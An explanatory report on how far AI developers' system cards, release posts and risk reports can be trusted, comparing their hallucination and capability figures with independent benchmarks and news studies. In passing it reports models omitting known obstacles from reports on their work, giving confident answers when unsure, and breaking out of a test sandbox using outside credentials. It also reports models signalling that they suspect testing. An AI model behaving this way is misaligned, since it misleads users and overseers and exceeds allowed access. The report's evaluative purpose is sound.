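# How reliable are AI developers' own statements about their models' errors and capabilities?

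## What AI developers publish about their models, and who relies on it

The companies that build large AI models also publish most of what the public knows about them. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, it publishes test scores, a description of the model's known faults and some assessment of the dangers it might pose. Outsiders run their own tests, but many can start only once the model is on sale, and the company may never reveal some facts, such as what went into the training data. A disclosure is any public statement by a developer about its own model's errors, abilities or risks, whether voluntary or required by law.

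### Basic terms

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. This basic procedure doesn't check sentences against facts, so an invented date can read as fluently as a correct one. Developers train the model first on an enormous amount of text, then to answer questions, follow instructions and operate tools such as a web browser. Many current models work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with little human involvement.

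A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court ruling that never existed. A model that lacks the answer can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know. How reliable a model looks from the same set of answers depends on how one counts hallucinations and abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of difficult factual questions answered without web search. The model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. That 27% is the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is the wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, here 27 out of 39.9, or about 68%. Anthropic's main measure was right answers minus wrong answers, which comes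 to about 33 points.

A model that guesses more usually gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reported this trade-off in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which abstained less and so gave more of both.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is how testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time to get a model's best performance. Current models have "effort" settings that control how long they work on a problem before answering, so the same model can have several scores on the same benchmark. The score also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on one data-analysis benchmark correctly in all five attempts. The figure would have been the same or higher if OpenAI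 had counted a question as solved when at least one attempt succeeded.

In a first-party evaluation the developer tests its own model, and in a third-party evaluation someone else tests it. If a developer runs an outsider's benchmark on its own model and publishes the score, that is still first-party evidence, because the developer ran the test. Some evaluations are harder to classify. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, so the tests were run by an outside company, but one that sold competing products.

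### Kinds of disclosure

The release post announces a model on the company's website, and its main readers are customers, software developers and the press. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, presented the pair of models as "a new standard for professional work". Such posts usually include a table or chart comparing benchmark scores with those of rivals. OpenAI put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the lead was on a measure that gives partial credit, with Astra running at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded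 nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The comparison may still be fair despite these differences.

Developers also repeat customers' claims in their release posts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relayed a claim from the payments company Stripe that the model had completed a migration in a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Developers can publish release posts without outside approval. Outsiders cannot rerun Stripe's migration to check the claim, as they can with public benchmarks.

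The system card (some companies call it a model card) is the longer document that a developer publishes with a model, giving test results, known limits and safety measures. Its readers are researchers, regulators, journalists and the more careful customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a detailed report of the company's work to understand the model and reduce its risks. Judging by its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less on how often the model is wrong about ordinary facts than on whether it schemes. The section on hallucinations starts on page 19 and ends by page 20. Alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend, runs from page 20 to page 43, and how well people can monitor the model takes up almost thirty more pages.

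System cards also contain most of developers' admissions, which are disclosures that go against their commercial interest, such as reported flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of a series of long commentaries on system cards, discusses several from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on the same day as the release post. OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also reported that it had seen them become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model gave confident answers when it was unsure.

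Outside testers see some models before release, and the cards often include their findings. These testers check only parts of the model, and they do not audit the card. They also work fast. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before release, and SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, testers often need 20 business days or more.

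Many people will read only a summary of the card. OpenAI published a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full document, and reported there that the model was "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the one before. In its post on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised its alignment assessment in a few sentences and referred readers to the card for the rest. Its main point was that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model.

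A safety framework covers future models as well as present ones. The developer names the dangerous capabilities it will watch for, sets thresholds, and commits to safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The intended readers are policymakers, the public, and in practice the company's own staff, who have to apply the framework. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry under its framework. It also rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to the public. Outsiders may contribute tests, but the company decides whether its model has reached a threshold.

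In a risk report, a developer argues from test results, safeguards and experience that the danger from its models is at some stated level. Anthropic published one in August 2026. It makes numbered claims that together support a conclusion, and when the company has a new model, it reviews which claims still hold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The model's greater abilities weakened two of the eight claims, and five were unchanged. The remaining claim concerned the model's ability to act covertly, which had grown, though not enough in Anthropic's view to break the argument. Anthropic held that its conclusion still had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that a company that only ever reviews the latest small change may keep relying on an argument that no one would accept if it were new.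 Companies sometimes invite outside experts to review such reports.

Warnings shown to users are the shortest disclosures and reach the most people. Chat products typically have a line near the text box stating that the model can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The line contains hardly anything to verify, since it includes no error rate and no guidance on which kinds of answers to distrust.

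Executives also describe their models to reporters, customers and investors in briefings and interviews. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) covered the September 2026 briefing for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "a real shift in what kind of work people can delegate to AI". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". The company also said that Astra cut the time for researching a cat-sitter from 30 minutes to under five and a half. That comparison means little without knowing whether both searches found equally good cat-sitters. Reporters can press for such details, but no one reviews executives' remarks before they make them.

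### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and other researchers proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a "model card", a short document giving the model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by relevant conditions such as the demographic group of the people in the data. The blog post *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares the idea to the nutrition label on food. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that other researchers used "system card" for a document explaining how the parts of a complex system work together.

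In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for deception and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By withholding the model, OpenAI was also telling the public that it might be dangerous, a claim nobody without the model could test. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the worry reasonable at the time. According to him, the next model initially withheld from the public was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back for a much more specific reason, its skill at finding exploitable flaws in widely used software.

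In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that was mostly about risk. It described what outside experts had found when they tried to make the model misbehave, and it discussed hallucination at some length. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training data composition, citing competition and safety. Leading developers have largely kept to that pattern. The blog post on Claude 4 says competitive pressure is why the cards now mostly cover safety and no longer include the architecture and training data that a label was meant to list.

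The cards have also grown longer. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages, and Mowshowitz admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skipped parts of it. Developers now also revise the cards after publication and attach change logs.

### Three layers of a claim

A statement in a system card usually combines a raw result, the conditions of the test that produced it, and the developer's conclusion. These are fairly easy to separate in the biology section of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Among the raw results that Mowshowitz quotes, no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the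 other 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model. As for the conditions, participants had 16 hours, at least one team consisted of experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and teams had significant operational problems that came from the software around the model and not necessarily from the model itself. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at reviewing literature and running analyses, is a poor judge of what is new or important, and does not reach the second of the company's biology thresholds.

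These results are partly opinions, since nobody repeated the work without the model to see how long it took. The software trouble may have lowered the scores. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but points out that Anthropic has not made clear how high a number would have changed it.

Any one of the three layers can be wrong while the other two are right. Sometimes the number is wrong. For example, OpenAI reported in the change log to its GPT-6 Astra card that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

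In other cases the number is right but the description of the test is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level to "high". A customer who relied on the first version would have picked the wrong setting.

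Test results can also be a poor guide to ordinary use even when the developer describes the test conditions accurately. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But the new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings.

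Outsiders most dispute the conclusions that developers draw from their results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of hard science questions. A good score is evidence that a model can answer such questions, but companies often use it to support much broader claims about "reasoning".

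Numerical risk thresholds raise the same difficulty. Anthropic stated that using Mythos 5.2 internally had not doubled the speed of its AI research, which would have triggered a further threshold in its framework. Mowshowitz contrasts this with an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28; 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave two or more. The central estimate is below two, which supports Anthropic's statement, but the interval includes two, so the data do not justify a flat "no". A day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

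### Who relies on these documents

Reuel and colleagues observe that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly use the developer's reported results and run no evaluation of their own, partly because reading a table needs no computing power. A large firm can try a model on its own work before signing a contract, but a school or a small law office usually can't run enough tests to reveal an error that appears once in every few hundred answers.

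Regulators also use developers' figures. The European Union's AI Act makes benchmarks one of the ways to identify models that pose a systemic risk. In the United States, developers share some information with the government privately. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Lawyers and courts tend to use developers' statements later, when something has gone wrong and a dated record of what the company knew is useful. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission drew on the GPT-4 system card within weeks of its publication.

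Researchers are better placed to run their own tests, and many do. Reuel and colleagues found 211 purely third-party sources on the social impacts of AI models alone. But only the developer can speak with authority on some matters, such as where the training data came from and what the model cost to build. The evaluation profession is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR reports. Before a model's release, these organisations see what the developer chooses to show them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its launch. That version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

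## Measured error rates: developers' figures beside independent tests

How often a model is wrong depends on how often it lacks the answer and how often it then guesses instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the best-known account of both, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training produces some false statements for purely statistical reasons, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages them from saying "I don't know". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

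### Why training produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns which texts are probable. Kalai and colleagues proved that the resulting "base model" would in general still produce errors even if every statement in its training text were true. They did this by comparing writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods drawn at random. Any base model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One simply labels a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off, and an error if not. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, because it can't be giving the falsehoods much less probability than the truths. The result is a lower bound:

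error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

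The bound matters when sorting is hard, and sorting is hardest when there is no pattern to learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, illustrates this with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas obscure dates, dissertation titles and case numbers do not.

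*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a more concrete bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If many birthdays appear just once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms from the 20%, but the one that depends on the amount of training data falls to about half a percentage point by a billion examples.

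Some other errors have causes that a better model can fix. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. Reasoning cannot, however, recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

A finished product can still avoid hallucination. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of language in general, and the theorem covers only models built to model language well. For those models, the theorem implies that a developer has to train the guessing out afterwards.

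### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore scores higher on average than an abstention if it has any chance of being right. In OpenAI's example, again a birthday, a blind guess of "September 10" is right one time in 365, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

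Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess with probability *p* of being right becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score of a guess at four levels of confidence.

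| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

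Some human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, but AI benchmarks mostly don't. The paper examined ten popular ones, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper therefore argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

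The arithmetic is convincing, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in real products comes from benchmark scoring. The paper offers a theory and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that trains a model with changed scoring. The theory is also convenient for developers, because outsiders write many of the benchmarks. Developers still decide what to train for and which scores to publish. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledges in the post that accuracy-only scoring dominates model cards as well as leaderboards.

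### One test, several error rates

The same post gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI tested two of its smaller models, the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are derived from them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
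|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ all not right | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 46% | 24% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, so someone choosing from a typical leaderboard would pick it even though it gave a false answer to three questions in four. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. In the last row, both models score below zero, which is what a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score. That program would be useless, so the scores in the last row aren't enough to judge a model by either.

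The error rate is the relevant figure for a user who asks questions like SimpleQA's and believes every reply. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given needs the accuracy among attempted answers, which was below half for both models. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to produce the right one, and o4-mini's rate shows that it almost never declined. People often misread this rate as the chance that a given answer is false.

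Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because the term has more than one definition. OpenAI's post uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate, which was 26% for one model and 75% for the other. The best-known independent test's definition gives 33% and 99% for the same answers. A reader who saw 26% from a developer and 33% from an outside tester might suspect one of them of misrepresenting the results, even though both had counted the same answers.

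### What developers report

For GPT-5.2's system card, from late 2025, OpenAI tested the model on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the answers. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because each response makes many claims. If errors were independent, a 0.8% error rate per claim would produce a 5.8% rate per response at seven or eight claims each. The rate per response is more relevant to someone who acts on whole answers.

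Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%, but its size depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 Thinking made a major error in 8.8% of responses on this test, up from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The share of faulty responses then fell by about a third from GPT-5.1's rate, which is about a fifth below GPT-5's.

Developers also publish relative reductions in errors without giving the error rates themselves. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that traces published claims to their sources, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 60% to 30% are both 50% reductions, but a hospital would want to know which had happened. OpenAI also claimed 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations in which users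 had flagged a factual error. Those conversations contain only the kinds of error that users catch, and people miss many errors in fluent text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release post of September 2026, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, such as having access to a tool that it lacks, rather than factual errors in general. The score is in the table of alignment results, and OpenAI also says in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If that is the same test, the score is little evidence of how often Astra gets dates or dosages wrong.

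The published figures also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for *Fortune*. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in one from about 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%. OpenAI told her that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

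This is plausible, and the eight-point gap between the two models would probably survive noise of that size. But with that much noise, nobody should read much into a difference between 4% and 2%. A reader could normally work out part of the uncertainty from the number of test items, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give that number. With 100 items, a measured rate of about 4% would be compatible with a true rate from roughly 2% to 10%. With 1,000 items, the range would be about 3% to 6%. Establishing a very low rate takes far more checking. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, as a vendor of medical software once advertised, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors.

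Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is more useful on this point because it splits answers into right, wrong and unsure, so outsiders can compute whichever rate they need. The card reports a hallucination rate of 68% on the hard factual test. It also reports a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's makers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives the multilingual results as 12.1% wrong and 55.2% unsure, which leaves about a third right and a hallucination rate of only 18%. A single hallucination rate for Mythos Preview would be meaningless without the name of the test, because the model guessed on most of what it didn't know in one test and on less than a fifth of it in the other.

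### AA-Omniscience: guessing from memory

The most widely cited outside figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial models. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, which models answer from memory. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, which is the kind of penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues wanted. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

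Accuracy and willingness to decline a question turned out to be quite separate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that this Google model had the highest accuracy of any model, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered 41% of all questions wrongly and almost never declined. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate on a later version of Artificial Analysis' table, at 1%. A model can reach 1% by declining nearly everything, so the rate needs to appear beside accuracy.

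By autumn 2026 the best models had improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision, gives hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at "high" effort. At maximum effort, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Three of the leading models show the trade-off. Artificial Analysis publishes the net scores, the first two hallucination rates and Fable's accuracy; the other numbers are approximate and derived from those.

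| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Fable gives the most correct answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Fable's extra nine points in correct answers may be worth the added errors for brainstorming, where someone will check everything anyway, but surely not for looking up a drug interaction. These results also fit Anthropic's admission in its system card that Fable 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor.

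Outside tests can also check whether a model has improved as its developer claims. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same on an unrelated test of factual knowledge. Astra's hallucination rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. The 4.2% and 51% rates come from different tests and cannot be compared.

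The independent figures also have weaknesses. An AI agent generated the questions, so some of the answers in the key may be wrong. The launch article gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one sentence and 26% in another. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November don't show that the newer model is worse. The firm publishes a tenth of its questions, and a developer could train on those, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

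The rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in about a year, as one would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right that models guess because scoring rewards it. After a prominent table began to penalize guessing, at least one developer's models largely stopped guessing. This doesn't prove the theory, since Google may have changed its training for other reasons.

### HalluHard: citing sources in a conversation

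*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on something closer to research work than quiz questions, which people rarely ask them. It used 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model played the user and asked follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

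For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge then extracted individual claims from the answers and looked up the cited sources, using full texts and PDFs where possible. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support what the model had attributed to it. In one published example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the citation exists would miss this kind of error.

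Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, with an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with its thinking mode on had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. Search mostly eliminated invented sources but did much less to prevent models from misreporting real ones. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. On programming, where the authors judged whole responses for invented packages and functions, Opus's hallucination rate was slightly higher with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%).

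More reasoning effort does not reliably reduce errors either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. According to the researchers, models that reason more write longer and more detailed answers, and so make more claims that can fail.

These rates are alarming, but the 60% figure counts true statements with the wrong citation as hallucinations, so it does not mean that 60% of the statements were false. A model without web access must also cite from memory, which few users would ask of it. The material was deliberately hard, with half of the research questions drawn from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each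 other on 92.5%, and this check covered only about 120 claims from one of the four subjects. To save money, the researchers had the judge assess only up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject, but that is enough to make sampling error small compared with these other problems.

In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some made up and others real but obscure. Models more often declined questions about the invented works and guessed at those about the obscure ones. This fits the expected-score calculation in the guessing argument, because a model has some chance of guessing correctly about a paper it half remembers, but none with an invented one.

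### Why one model can have a rate of 1% and a rate of 70%

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, has published a test since 2023 that requires no knowledge from the model. Each model summarises a document it is given, and a classifier that Vectara trained checks whether the summary contains anything the document doesn't support. In the first published results, GPT-4 had an error rate of 3%. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and more varied documents, and several leading models had error rates above 10%.

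The table collects rates for three models that people tested in different ways.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | LongFact, long answers on well-documented topics, no web search | Claims found false or unsupported | about 1% |
| GPT-5 | HalluHard, no web search | Mostly claims that the cited source doesn't support | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI's ChatGPT-style prompts | Incorrect claims | 0.8% |
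| GPT-5.2 Thinking | HalluHard, with web search | As above | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vectara, 2025 documents | Summaries with unsupported content | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HalluHard, no web search | As above | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among all not right | 88% |

The biggest reason for the spread is probably the choice of questions. LongFact's questions are about subjects that the web covers thoroughly, and the theory of pretraining errors predicts that models will do well on facts that appear many times in their training text. HalluHard's questions target facts that appear rarely. Benchmark makers also drop questions once models can answer them, so a good benchmark is harder than ordinary use. OpenAI built the safety tests in its GPT-6 Astra card around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns there that the error rates don't represent average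 traffic.

The information available to the model matters nearly as much. A model summarising a document has the text, a model with search can look facts up, and a model tested on AA-Omniscience has only its memory. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's answers may be wrong, so there is hardly any room to improve. Without search, GPT-5-thinking-mini scored 22%. The models differ in size, but most of that gap must come from search.

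Error rates also depend on the denominator. The same wrong answers gave Gemini 4 Carbon rates of both 5% and 11% in AA-Omniscience. As a model learns more, the questions it still fails to answer correctly tend to be the hardest ones. A hallucination rate measured only on those questions can therefore stay high even as users meet fewer errors. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response, which gave 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, and on whether unsupported statements are counted along with false ones.

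Finally, the judges differ. The usual method for LongFact checks each claim against short excerpts from search results. Fan and colleagues built their own judge partly because such excerpts can omit the passage that would confirm or refute a claim. On their own material, the older method agreed with humans on 81.8% of decisions about content, six points less than their judge did. The difference in judges accounts for some of the gap between 1% and 72%, but far less than half.

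So when a system card reports a low error rate and an outside test finds a high one, the developer's figure is rarely false. OpenAI's 0.8% may be accurate for the prompts it used. But a law firm would be mistaken to apply it to legal research, since the same model with web search had an error rate of 35.6% on HalluHard's legal questions. Those questions are harder than typical legal work, and the models tested are now a year old, but the questions are much closer to what the firm does than OpenAI's prompts are.

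### Errors in real use

Some studies examine the answers products give people rather than benchmark results. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest such study of news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current events. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

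The 20% is closer to an error rate than the 45%, which people often quote as one. The broadcasters compete with these products for readers, and they tested consumer versions on questions they chose themselves. They also had no baseline for how often news articles or ordinary search results would fail the same inspection. Still, trained journalists read each answer, a level of review that few benchmarks have.

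Google shows AI Overviews, short generated answers, above its ordinary search results. In 2026 *The New York Times* had the start-up Oumi test them on SimpleQA's questions. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. More than half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, much as in HalluHard. Google replied that the study had serious flaws and did not reflect what people search for.

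Google's objection is reasonable, because SimpleQA's questions were written to be difficult for models, and if about 3% of the answer key is wrong, that could explain up to a third of the apparent errors in the second round. The newspaper also multiplied the error rate by Google's trillions of searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an Overview. But only Google could measure the error rate on real searches, and its objection would be more convincing if it published that figure.

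Court decisions provide a different kind of count. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, now keeps a public database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI system. It held about 500 cases by November 2025. Charlotin says new cases rose that year from about two a week to two or three a day.

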